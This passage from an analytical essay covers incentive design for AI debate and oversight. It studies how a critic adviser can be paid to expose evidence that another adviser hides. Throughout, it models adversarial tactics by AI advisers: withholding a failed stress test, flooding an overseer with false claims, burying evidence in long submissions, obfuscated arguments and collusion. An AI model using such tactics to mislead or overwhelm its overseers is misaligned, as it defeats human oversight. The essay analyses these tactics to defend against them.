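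The main objection is that a stake can exclude honest claimants who have run out of points. If B starts with 16 points and each claim requires 8, two mistaken rejections leave it unable to make a third claim. With a hit rate of 0.6, there is a 16% chance that this happens on its first two genuine claims. Zhong raises a similar objection to charging authors money, since a low fee deters nobody and a high one excludes researchers without rich institutions. He thinks points that people can earn are fairer, provided nobody can buy or transfer them. The designer could give AI advisers a new balance for each case, so that bad luck in one doesn't silence B in the next. Advisers shouldn't be able to lend each other points, because a group could then pool them to fund a long run of false claims.

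### Making the losing side pay the costs

*Rule 37* of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (2010) can make either side in a dispute over withheld evidence pay the other's costs. A party can ask a judge to order its opponent to disclose something. If the judge agrees, the opponent normally pays the reasonable costs of the request, including lawyers' fees. If the judge refuses, the party that made the request pays what the opponent spent resisting it. If each side is partly right, the judge may divide the costs.

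The opponent can't avoid payment by handing over the evidence after the request. The rule also treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. Both provisions would suit AI advisers. Without them, A could wait until B made a claim and then produce the stress test without penalty, or give an answer that revealed nothing.

The losing side doesn't have to pay if its position was "substantially justified" or if payment would be unjust for some other reason. This protects people who make a reasonable argument and lose. An AI scheme could be more specific and waive the penalty when B has correctly identified an undisclosed document and the only disagreement is about its importance.

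The exception can also make the penalty too rare to deter anyone. Before 1970, a judge could award costs only after finding that the loser had acted without substantial justification. The committee that revised the rule cited a survey in which judges had awarded costs in one of about 50 disputes. It therefore changed the rule so that the loser would pay unless the judge found a reason to excuse them. Enforcement still seems weak. The law firm Babst Calland describes these awards as "rarely imposed". Stevenson, who has decided such disputes, writes in *Want to Recover Attorney Fees under Rule 37?* that winning one doesn't guarantee an award.

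An equally reluctant overseer would have the same problem. If it imposes a penalty of 24 on only one in 50 of the spurious claims it rejects, B expects to lose 0.48 per rejected claim. That is less than the 1.5 needed in the first example, so a penalty of 3 on every rejected claim would deter B better.

Another objection to copying Rule 37 is that the cost of a dispute may have little to do with the right penalty. A program can reject an invented document for almost nothing. That may not matter, because if the bounty is 6 and only one in a thousand such claims succeeds, a penalty of about 0.006 is enough to make them unprofitable on average. But an argument about whether a test matters could cost A 15 in computing time, and a genuine claimant who succeeds 60% of the time would lose money on average if the penalty were above 9. A could even prolong the argument to frighten B off. A cap on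 recoverable costs would help.

The rule also requires the party seeking the evidence to try to get it informally before going to the judge. If B had to ask A for the stress test before filing a claim, A could quickly clear up many mistakes by pointing to the page where it had disclosed the result. But if A faces no penalty for disclosing on request, it can withhold everything and wait to see what B asks for. A smaller penalty for evidence that A produces only when asked would reduce that incentive.

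### Excluding repeat offenders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who report financial misconduct, which makes its whistleblower programme one of the closest human analogies to an omission bounty. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), an award is between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects in a case that brings sanctions of more than $1 million. In fiscal year 2025, it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275.

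Most unsuccessful applicants lose only the award they hoped for. The agency refuses some applications, for example, because its investigators never used the information. Under the programme's rules, in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, it can permanently exclude someone who makes three or more award applications that are frivolous or have no plausible connection between the tip and the case. It can also exclude someone for a single material false statement made knowingly and willfully.

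For the first three frivolous applications, the agency has to warn the applicant and allow 30 days to withdraw. Withdrawn applications don't count towards exclusion. After those three, the applicant gets no more warnings. This gives a person who misunderstood the rules a chance to learn them and limits how often others can exploit the leniency.

Adviser B should be able to withdraw a claim without penalty only before the overseer indicates how it will rule. Otherwise, B could file ten weak claims, see which ones the overseer was about to reject, and withdraw those. One SEC order describes a claimant who had filed hundreds of applications over the years and repeatedly withdrew claims after submitting them.

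The SEC rarely bars anyone from its programme. In 2021 it announced bars on two people who had each filed hundreds of frivolous award applications and ignored repeated warnings, and in the 2025 fiscal year it barred five claimants. The rule counts award applications, though, and doesn't directly limit tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and more than 14,000 the year before.

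Barring a claimant also creates a conflict of interest, because the agency that decides on the bar then avoids having to consider payment. One claimant argued that the SEC's bar looked like an attempt to avoid paying, but the SEC ruled against the claimant. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warns that a recent rise in denials could discourage honest whistleblowers as well as frivolous ones. Designers who pay bounties from their own budget have a similar reason to reject expensive claims, so someone else should decide who is barred from making claims.

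The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the US government's behalf over fraud against it. If the government leaves the case to the person who brought it and the defendant wins, the court may make that person pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in *Omni v. MD Spine*, quoted an earlier ruling that such awards are "reserved for rare and special circumstances", and the Ninth Circuit (2022) called its own test for a clearly frivolous case "stringent". Courts do sometimes impose these fees, as in *United States ex rel. Bain v. Georgia Gulf Corporation*, where the Fifth Circuit upheld an award against a claimant whose suit the trial court had found frivolous or vexatious.

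A high threshold for penalties protects honest claimants, but it also means that weak claims carry almost no risk. This may matter more for AI advisers than for people. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 well-known human whistleblowers. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, money played a role in 27% of cases, and at least 57% suffered retaliation. The study included only successful reports, so it can't show what deters false ones. Still, people who speak up despite retaliation may tolerate a penalty that would silence an adviser trained only on reward. They may also refrain from false claims that such an adviser would make whenever doing so increased its reward.

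Exclusion also works differently for AI systems, because banning one copy of B achieves little if the next copy behaves the same way, and banning the whole model leaves A without an opponent. The overseer could instead keep hearing B but require a larger stake or more complete evidence with each claim. If B's record affects only how the overseer treats future cases, the designer has to include those cases in B's training reward to give B an incentive to protect its record.

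### Paying an adviser to leave a good submission alone

The designer could reward B for correctly saying that nothing important is missing, instead of increasing the penalty for false claims. DeepMind did not give its critics this reward.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on models that receive criticism. A model answered a science question, then received a message that challenged its answer, asked it to check, or agreed with it, without revealing the right answer. The model then answered again and received a reward that depended on both answers.

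| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

On tests in chemistry, biology and earth science, the full method raised average accuracy after criticism from 38.15% to 51.49% for a small model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a larger one. The researchers also added the parts of the method to the larger model one at a time. The figures below are percentages of all questions.

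| Training | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
| Reward for all four cases | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| Adjusted weights for the four cases | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| Separate step to choose the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

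When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model changed its answer more often, but the new mistakes nearly cancelled out the corrections. Compared with that reward, rewarding the four cases separately nearly doubled the corrections and led the model to change slightly fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones was still higher than before training, and fell below that level only after the researchers adjusted the weights. The last step isn't evidence for the reward, because it uses another model to choose an answer after the discussion.

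The experiment applies most closely to A or the overseer, because either may have to decide whether to give in to an objection. Training the overseer this way might raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate, which would widen the range of workable penalties. Applying the method to B is more speculative. B would get 1.0 for exposing a real omission and 0.6 for correctly reporting that A's submission was complete. It would lose 1.0 for a false claim and 0.1 for missing an omission.

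If B thinks there is a probability *c* that something is missing, it then does better to make a claim when

*c* − (1 − *c*) > 0.6(1 − *c*) − 0.1*c*,

which means that *c* has to be above about 0.59. Without any reward or penalty for silence, the threshold would be 0.5. An adviser that never looks would still earn a fair amount. If four out of five submissions are complete, it earns 0.46 per case by always staying silent, compared with 0.68 for an adviser that finds every omission and invents none. The difference of 0.22 has to cover the cost of searching.

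Increasing the penalty for missed omissions would give B more reason to search, but it would also encourage guessing. With a penalty of 1.0 instead of 0.1, B should make a claim whenever it is more than 44% sure. Xu and colleagues saw something similar with the penalty for answers that stayed wrong. When they raised it from 0 to 0.1, the share of questions where the model corrected itself rose from 3.48% to 5.09%, but at 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model changed more right answers to wrong ones.

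The main objection is that the designer has to know whether A's submission was complete. Xu and colleagues used questions with known answers, and a designer could create similar training cases by deciding which documents A leaves out. In a real case, nobody may know. If the overseer gives B a reward of 0.6 whenever no omission comes to light, B can also earn it by keeping quiet about the stress test. Exposing the test earns *s* − (1 − *s*) on average, which is more than 0.6 only if the hit rate is above 0.8. If the hit rate is lower, the reward for restraint gives B an incentive to help A hide the evidence. That reward should therefore be used only when the designer already knows whether the submission was complete.

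### Small deductions agreed by peers

Zhong's proposal also penalises bad reviewing, an approach that suits claims that are poor but not clearly dishonest. An author could report a reviewer, and the other reviewers of the same paper would judge the complaint. If they upheld it almost unanimously and the senior reviewer in charge confirmed their decision, the reported reviewer would receive a warning or lose some points, but could appeal.

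Zhong argues that severe penalties leave most bad reviewing unpunished. In 2025 the CVPR conference rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because reviewers involved with them had abandoned their duties or written extremely poor reviews. Organisers need very strong evidence to justify such a penalty, so a reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper is unlikely to face it, although many such reviews can do a lot of harm. Smaller penalties would let organisers act in these cases, and an occasional wrongful penalty would do less damage.

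Requiring unanimity protects honest claimants, but it lets many bad claims go unpunished. Suppose three AI judges review each rejected claim, and each has an 80% chance of voting to penalise a bad claim and a 10% chance of voting to penalise an honest one. If their mistakes are independent, all three vote to penalise a bad claim 51% of the time and an honest one 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the chance of punishing an honest claim is still 10%. The designer therefore needs judges that tend to make different mistakes.

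Zhong acknowledges that reviewers could vote out of personal grudges, but thinks this risk is better than having almost no penalties. No experiment has tested the proposal. In a version for AI advisers, the judges' rewards shouldn't depend on whether B wins, so neither A nor any adviser competing for the same bounty could be a judge.

### Telling mistakes from fabrication

The SEC's rules allow exclusion after one false statement only if it is proved to be deliberate. For a language model, the designer can usually base the penalty on checkable facts instead, such as whether the source exists and which documents B opened.

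| What the overseer finds | A reasonable consequence |
|---|---|
| B invented the document or altered its words | A large penalty, and stricter evidence requirements for future claims |
| A had plainly disclosed the result, and B's logs show that it read that passage | A moderate penalty |
| A had disclosed the result in unusual words that B could have missed | A small penalty, or none if B withdraws promptly |
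| A omitted the result, but it hardly matters | A small penalty, larger if B called the result decisive |
| The overseer can't settle the claim | No bounty and no penalty |

The largest penalty should apply only after B has had its chance to correct the quotation. The small penalties still have to exceed the lower limit for that kind of claim. Otherwise, B will submit irrelevant documents instead of invented ones.

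Some rules penalise false claims indirectly. For example, a critic that must name its own answer has something to lose when it attacks a correct one. The designer should count such losses before adding another penalty, since together they might deter an honest adviser from making true claims.

### Charging the adviser that withheld the evidence

As earlier sections explained, charging A for B's bounty discourages A from hiding evidence and removes the profit from planted omissions. Human institutions also make the withholder pay. Rule 37 charges the party whose silence caused the dispute, and the SEC pays its awards entirely from penalties on people who broke securities law.

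Under the SEC's version, the offender loses much more than the whistleblower gains. Suppose a company faces a $10 million penalty and the whistleblower would receive at most $3 million of it. A secret payment of $5 million would leave both better off, even before counting the whistleblower's risk of getting nothing. Charging A exactly what B receives removes this difference.

Another court sanction, under Rule 37, usually bars a party from later using evidence it failed to disclose. This works when the party was saving something helpful as a surprise, but it would do little here, because A benefits if nobody can use the failed stress test. The rule also lets the judge tell the jury about the failure to disclose or treat disputed facts as proven, which is more useful here. Similarly, if A refuses to hand over a stress test that it clearly has, the overseer could assume that the product failed.

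If A is charged for the bounty, it will sometimes pay for an omission that never happened. With a bounty of 6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, each spurious claim costs A 1.2 on average. Giving A the penalty B pays for a failed claim compensates A for false accusations and keeps the advisers' interests opposed. With a penalty of 5, A gains and B loses 2.8 on average from each spurious claim.

But receiving B's penalty also gives A a reason to trap B. A could disclose the stress test in one obscure sentence on page 4,000, wait for B to claim that it was missing, and collect 5. To prevent this, A should receive the penalty only if a reasonable overseer would have noticed the disclosure.

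## Limiting the number and length of objections

A penalty deters false claims only if the overseer has time to check them. Suppose Adviser A hid the failed stress test and Adviser B files one claim about it. The rules also let A accuse B of omissions, so A files 19 false claims. The overseer can check only five of the 20 claims and picks them at random, so B's claim has a 25% chance of being checked.

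A can gain from flooding even if the overseer rejects every false claim it checks, because checking them uses up the overseer's attention. In the earlier example, A gains 10 from winning the verdict and loses 6 if B exposes the test, a difference of 16. Hiding B's claim 75% of the time is therefore worth 0.75 × 16 = 12 to A. On average, 4.75 of the five checked claims are A's, so a penalty above about 2.5 for each rejected claim would make this flood unprofitable. But if A filed 999 claims instead, the chance that the overseer checks B's claim would fall to 0.5%, and A would still be penalized for at most five rejections.

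Giving each adviser its own share of the checking time would stop A's claims from displacing B's, but B could still fill its own share with guesses. It also wouldn't help when several advisers use one queue.

### Burying evidence in a long submission

A can also flood the overseer with documents before B makes any claim. If A puts the failed test on one of 10,000 pages, an overseer who reads 100 random pages has a 1% chance of seeing it, even if the rules count the test as disclosed. A heavy penalty for omissions encourages this, as the patent office found with long lists of references.

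*Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) gives some reason to think that competition helps an overseer with little time. Jain and Whitmeyer cite an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. In their model, two sellers each decide how much to reveal about their own product, and a buyer chooses between them. The attention the buyer needs to move her belief from μ to *x* is *k*(*x* − μ)². If she starts at 0.5, reaching 0.9 takes four times as much attention as reaching 0.7.

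When studying information takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer learns as much as she would if she controlled what the sellers revealed. She studies only one seller's information, and that seller gains nothing by holding back because she could switch to the other. However, the model lets her put in less effort by studying a less detailed version of whatever a seller offers, much like reading a fair summary, and a 10,000-page submission doesn't give her that option.

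The designer could let A submit as many pages as it liked, but count evidence as disclosed only if it appeared in a summary short enough for the overseer to read in full. B would earn a bounty for material evidence that appeared only in the remaining pages. Unlike a charge for each page, this rule gives A no reason to hold pages back. For example, A could report forty complaints about overheating in one line and say where to find them.

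### Comparing the limits

A limit that works well against spurious claims can do harm when A really has left out a lot. The table compares two hypothetical cases in which B could make 20 claims and the overseer can check five.

| Limit | Only the stress test is genuine | All 20 omissions are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of five claims | B has to choose, and will include the stress test if it knows which claim is genuine | The overseer never hears about 15 of them |
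| Ranked list, with bounties for the top five | The overseer checks the stress test early | All can go on record, but B has little reason to look for more than five |
| Fee that rises with each claim | B stops after a few spurious claims | B can file many more, especially if the overseer refunds fees for upheld claims |
| Grouping of duplicates | Helps only if the spurious claims resemble one another | One check can cover several related omissions |
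| Random checks with larger penalties | Spurious claims stop paying, but any that B still files can hide the stress test | The overseer learns about only five |

A cap is easy to enforce, and the designer can make it less harsh by counting only rejected claims toward it. B can then continue until the overseer has rejected five. If the overseer upholds a share *u* of B's claims, B gets 5/(1 − *u*) checks on average. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, that is 50 checks if all of B's claims are genuine and just over five if all are spurious. The overseer doesn't have to make all 50 checks, because after upholding several claims in a row it can send A's submission back as incomplete.

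Ranking keeps the lesser omissions available in case the overseer has time for them. It works best when the bounty depends on an omission's value. With a flat bounty, B would start with the claims that are easiest to prove and might rank the stress test sixth.

If the fee rises with each claim, B can file its first few claims for a small fee. Suppose the fee is 0.3 for the first claim and rises by 0.3 for each one after that. With a bounty of 6, a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, a genuine claim earns 4.8 on average and a spurious one 1.2, before fees. If the overseer checks every claim but never refunds the fee, B can profitably file three spurious claims or 15 genuine ones. If it refunds the fee for upheld claims, B can profitably file four spurious claims or 79 genuine ones, so a refund greatly helps an adviser that has found many genuine omissions.

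The fee also deters A's original flood of claims. Filing 19 claims would cost A 57, far more than the 12 it hoped to gain, whereas a flat fee of 0.3 would cost it only 5.7. But this works only if the overseer keeps the fee for claims it never checks, which means B also loses the fee on genuine claims that go unchecked. If the overseer checks a quarter of all claims, a genuine one has a 20% chance of success, so B will stop filing once the fee reaches 1.5 instead of 24.

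Grouping works well for omissions with something in common. B could file one claim that A left out forty complaints about overheating, and the overseer could check five of them at random. If half were spurious, all five would be genuine only about 2% of the time. The overseer shouldn't group results just because they look alike, though. The vibration and heat tests from the earlier example change the decision only because they measure different things.

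If the overseer checks claims at random, the designer can keep B's expected loss from a spurious claim the same by dividing the usual penalty by the chance of a check. When a quarter of claims are checked, a penalty of 5 becomes 20, which works only if B has 20 to lose. The bounty has to increase by the same factor, or honest advisers will earn too little. Random checks suit training, where the aim is to discourage false claims over many cases, better than an actual decision, where the overseer may never see the evidence that matters.

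### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The curl project shows how flooding can overwhelm the people who check claims. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. From April 2019, people could earn money by reporting security flaws in it. This resembled an omission bounty because outsiders looked for what the developers had missed, and a small team had to check each claim.

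The scheme worked well for several years. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, says that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025.

AI-written reports were a large part of the problem, but not all of it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop". About 5% were genuine, so roughly three-quarters were wrong without being obvious slop. He suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who submitted these.

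Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability.

Threats to a reporter's reputation did little, because a newcomer to HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, could open another account. A rising fee would have the same weakness if an adviser could start again under a new name. Stenberg also decided against charging for reports, partly because international payments would have made extra work. That wouldn't matter for an AI adviser with a fee deducted in points. But he also expected a fee to discourage some people with genuine findings, and it could do the same to advisers.

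The curl project stopped paying for reports on January 31, 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's new policy, which said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". Money can't fully explain the increase in reports, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no similar increase.

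In February the project received only eight reports, one of which was genuine. But it had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, and Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *curl security moves again* that this might explain part of the drop. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI use, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the slop had stopped being a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities. AI tools were improving over the same period, so it isn't clear how much ending the bounty contributed to the better quality.

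The better reports increased the workload. Stenberg (2026) explained in *The pressure* that by May the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If each still took 1.5 to 12 hours, one a day would take roughly 10 to 84 hours a week. An honest adviser that finds many genuine omissions could overload an overseer in the same way, and penalties for false claims wouldn't help.

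The project then tried a cap of zero. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, although customers with support contracts still got help (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The developers feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week, one of them genuine (*Daniel's week*, August 8, 2026). He doesn't say what happened to the reports that people might have filed in July, so the closure may have lost some genuine ones. By late October the team felt overwhelmed again and asked people to report less serious flaws publicly, so that outsiders could help assess them.

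In November, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. As Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Most of the claims therefore overstated a real problem, much as B might overstate a minor omission. The developers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the number they confirmed.

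Stenberg also complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines, even when the problem is simple. He prefers a short opening paragraph followed by the full report. An overseer could set a word limit for the opening, as DeepMind did for its critics, and let B attach the evidence separately. The overseer would then read the attachment only if the opening gave it a reason to.

Discarding reports at random would have been risky. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the curl project brought forward its October release because of one rather significant flaw, which it fixed along with 21 less serious ones. Automatic checks are safer where possible. People who propose code changes to curl cause less trouble than people who report flaws, because about 200 automated jobs test each change before a developer has to look at it.

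By November the developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. But a designer can't infer from this that B would keep searching without a reward. People may report flaws for recognition or to help, while an adviser trained only on reward has neither motive.

### Making a flood cost more than the defence

Arbitrum One, a blockchain network, uses deposits to protect itself against floods of false claims. It processes transactions and reports the results to Ethereum, a larger network that doesn't repeat the calculations. Anyone has about a week to dispute a result. An attacker could therefore report many false results and wear out the defenders, who have to answer each one. Arbitrum's dispute procedure, BoLD, which *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) dates to February 2025 on Ethereum's main network, makes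 such an attack expensive:

1. Anyone who reports a result deposits 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency.
2. Someone who disagrees backs a different result, and the two sides narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller parts of the calculation.
3. Opening the two more detailed levels of the dispute takes further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH.
4. Ethereum performs the one step still in dispute and finds out which side is right.
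5. The side that was right gets its deposits back, and the other side forfeits its own.

The deposits get smaller at each level because an attacker that makes ten deposits at one level can force the defenders to make ten at the next. If each of the attacker's deposits is several times larger than each of the defenders', the attacker still spends more. Arbitrum estimates that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every $1 the defenders need, even when transaction fees are very high.

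A higher ratio requires larger deposits from everyone. Arbitrum calculated that a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, then about $2.56 billion, to open a challenge. Cartesi, which has its own system for settling such disputes, warns that large deposits shut out people who can't afford them. To address this, Arbitrum lets defenders pool their money.

*Fraud Proof Protocols*, on Arbitrum's research site, gives a formula for the best deposit in a simpler case. If an attacker has a budget *T*, each deposit is *D*, and answering a claim costs *a*, the defenders need at most

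(*T*/*D*)*a* + *D*.

A larger deposit *D* leaves the defenders fewer false claims to answer, but they have to make a deposit too. If the attacker has a budget of *T* and the defenders need *a* to answer each claim, the defenders' total is lowest when *D* = √(*Ta*), where it equals 2√(*Ta*). If *T* is 100 and *a* is 1, the best deposit is 10. The attacker can then make ten claims, and the defenders need 10 to answer them and 10 for their own deposit. A deposit of either 5 or 20 would raise the total from 20 to 25.

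Deposits are safer in BoLD than they would be for omission claims, for two reasons. First, Ethereum can settle the final step exactly, so honest defenders don't lose deposits through mistaken rulings. By contrast, with a hit rate of 0.8, an adviser that filed 20 genuine omission claims would lose four deposits on average. Second, a calculation has only one correct result, so anyone who puts forward many different results must be making false claims. Many omission claims from B could all be genuine, because A may have left out a lot.

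Refunds can be complicated even with an exact referee. Ethereum's confirmation of the correct result doesn't identify which of the smaller deposits supported it, so the Arbitrum Foundation had to devise a further method for refunding them. Likewise, an overseer who agreed with B that A's submission was incomplete would still have to rule on each claim before returning its deposit.

### Arguments too long for either side to check

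Limits on the number and length of claims don't stop A from making one argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater divides a false claim into many parts, each short enough to satisfy any word limit. At least one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem using a number several hundred digits long, made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters, A and B, that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one range does, but has to guess which. A divides the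 range B picks into ten more, and they continue until the judge checks a single candidate. Unless B has been extraordinarily lucky, that candidate isn't a factor, and A wins.

Something similar could happen with omitted evidence. Suppose A argues that a machine is safe because each of its 5,000 parts passed its tests. The machine keeps failing in use, so B is confident that A has left out a bad result, but B can't tell which part it concerns. A bounty that requires B to name a document would pay it nothing. But the overseer can't side with B whenever B says there must be a flaw somewhere, because B could say that about every long argument, including the sound ones.

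### Estimating which parts are doubtful

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose as a solution, no longer requires B to find the flaw. A, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. B, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. A then picks one of them and says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a human can judge what remains. In the final round, A earns

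direction × (human's judgment − B's probability),

where the direction is +1 if A said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The human's judgment is 1 for true and 0 for false. If B said 0.3, A said "too low" and the claim is true, A gains 0.7 and B loses 0.7. If the claim is false, A loses 0.3. In earlier rounds, the comparison is between B's old and new probabilities instead of with a human's judgment, and the amounts at stake are smaller.

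Suppose exactly one of A's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. B can say that each claim has a 90% chance of being true, but that exactly one is false, so the argument as a whole fails. A then has to show that one of B's probabilities is wrong. Whichever claim A picks is probably true, so B's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If A obfuscates again in the next round, B's error shrinks to at most one point. A gets very little reward because it doesn't know which claim is false.

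Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument meets two conditions. First, the prover must be able to answer every smaller question into which it divides the problem. Second, the argument must be stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any few of its parts. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

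One of their examples is an argument that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. This gives ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument could be certain to fail, because it may contain exactly one error that is equally likely to be in any step.

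If the prover can't find a stable argument, it will lose on average even when its answer is right. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low whether or not the argument is stable, using more computing power than the prover but not enormously more.

That assurance holds only when each claim has few parts. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of parts. The factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The result is also recent and purely theoretical. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability.

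The stability condition is especially hard to meet for claims about omissions. If A claims that it has left nothing important out of 5,000 records, one missing record can make the claim false, so ρ is 5,000. An honest A could therefore lose when it argues that its submission is complete. It would have a better chance if it defended the product itself, using overlapping evidence such as several tests that would each have revealed the same weakness.

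## Testing the scheme and keeping critics searching

A successful bounty can remove the critic's incentive to keep searching. If Adviser B catches most omissions, Adviser A learns to disclose its evidence, leaving B little to find. Suppose A omits something material in 2% of cases, the bounty is 6, and a search costs B 0.5. Even if every search finds whatever is missing, B earns only 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 per case on average, so it loses 0.38 by searching. Winning the verdict would add another 0.2, but B would still lose by searching. B does better to stop looking, and A can then start hiding evidence again.

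The designer could raise the bounty above 25, since 2% of 25 is 0.5. But the penalty needed to deter false claims would rise in proportion, from 1.5 to more than 6 with a false-alarm rate of 0.2. A would also lose 25 for hiding a stress test that was worth 6 to the overseer.

### Planting known omissions

A better solution is to plant omissions. In some cases the designer removes a document from A's submission and pays B the usual bounty for reporting it. If the designer does this in a further 10% of cases, something is missing 12% of the time, and B earns an average of 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 per search.

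The right number of plants depends on how reliable B and the overseer are. If B finds 80% of what is missing and the overseer upholds 80% of B's genuine claims, a search earns B only 0.46. The designer would then need plants in about 11% of cases for B to break even.

The designer has to supply the reward for finding a planted omission, because A withheld nothing. Planting omissions doesn't bring back the collusion problem, since A doesn't choose which documents go missing. In a real decision, the designer also has to give the overseer the missing document before the overseer decides, whether or not B has found it.

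### Truebit's forced errors

Truebit, a system for checking calculations, uses the same idea. Ethereum can't carry out long calculations itself, so Truebit pays a "solver" to do them, and "verifiers" can challenge the answer. If solvers are nearly always right, verifiers earn almost nothing by checking. The design in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) therefore makes solvers give a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks, and pays a jackpot to verifiers who catch it:

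1. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a code for each that fixes the answer without revealing it.
2. A random number decides which answer the solver has to put forward. It depends partly on a secret that only the solver knows.
3. Verifiers commit to a challenge, or to none, before the solver reveals the secret.
4. If a verifier has challenged a forced error, the solver reveals the right answer and the verifier collects the jackpot.

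The customer therefore still gets a right answer, much as the overseer gets its missing document back.

Rare forced errors require large jackpots. If one task in 1,000 has a forced error, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of checking one task. The paper estimates that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation, but says the best rate depends partly on experiment. Planting omissions in 10% of cases allows a much smaller bounty.

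A verifier could also challenge every answer without checking any and wait for a jackpot. Truebit prevents this by requiring deposits larger than the average jackpot payout per task. Adviser B has less opportunity to challenge blindly, because it has to name the missing document.

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, propose dropping forced errors from Truebit, which Reitwießner helped design. They object that verifiers can't tell whether taking part will pay. They would instead choose two or more solvers at random and pay each a fixed fee if their answers agree. Each solver would have to prove it had done the work, using a record of its intermediate steps. If two solvers were chosen, an attacker who controlled a sixth of all solvers would control both at most 2.8% of the time. Koch and Reitwießner accept that only observation can show which design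 is better.

Their objection also applies to training. If only one case in 1,000 contains an omission, about 61% of training batches of 500 cases contain none, and those batches teach B nothing about searching. But their remedy is harder to copy. Two critics built from the same model may overlook the same document, and both can report, without looking, that nothing is missing. The designer would need logs of which documents each critic opened, and might also need to question the critics about the contents.

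### Paying for catches or charging for misses

The designer could instead pay B a regular fee and take money back when it misses something. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares these two approaches in a model of private regulators that inspect AI companies for a government. The model is only an analogy for opposed advisers, but it includes the same problem of success.

Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. Investing costs 1 and lets it catch 60% of unsafe companies; otherwise it catches none. Companies see this choice before deciding how to behave. Under a bounty, the government pays 1.2 for each catch. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator 1.2 but takes the money back from those that miss unsafe behaviour. The table gives a regulator's average profit.

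| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

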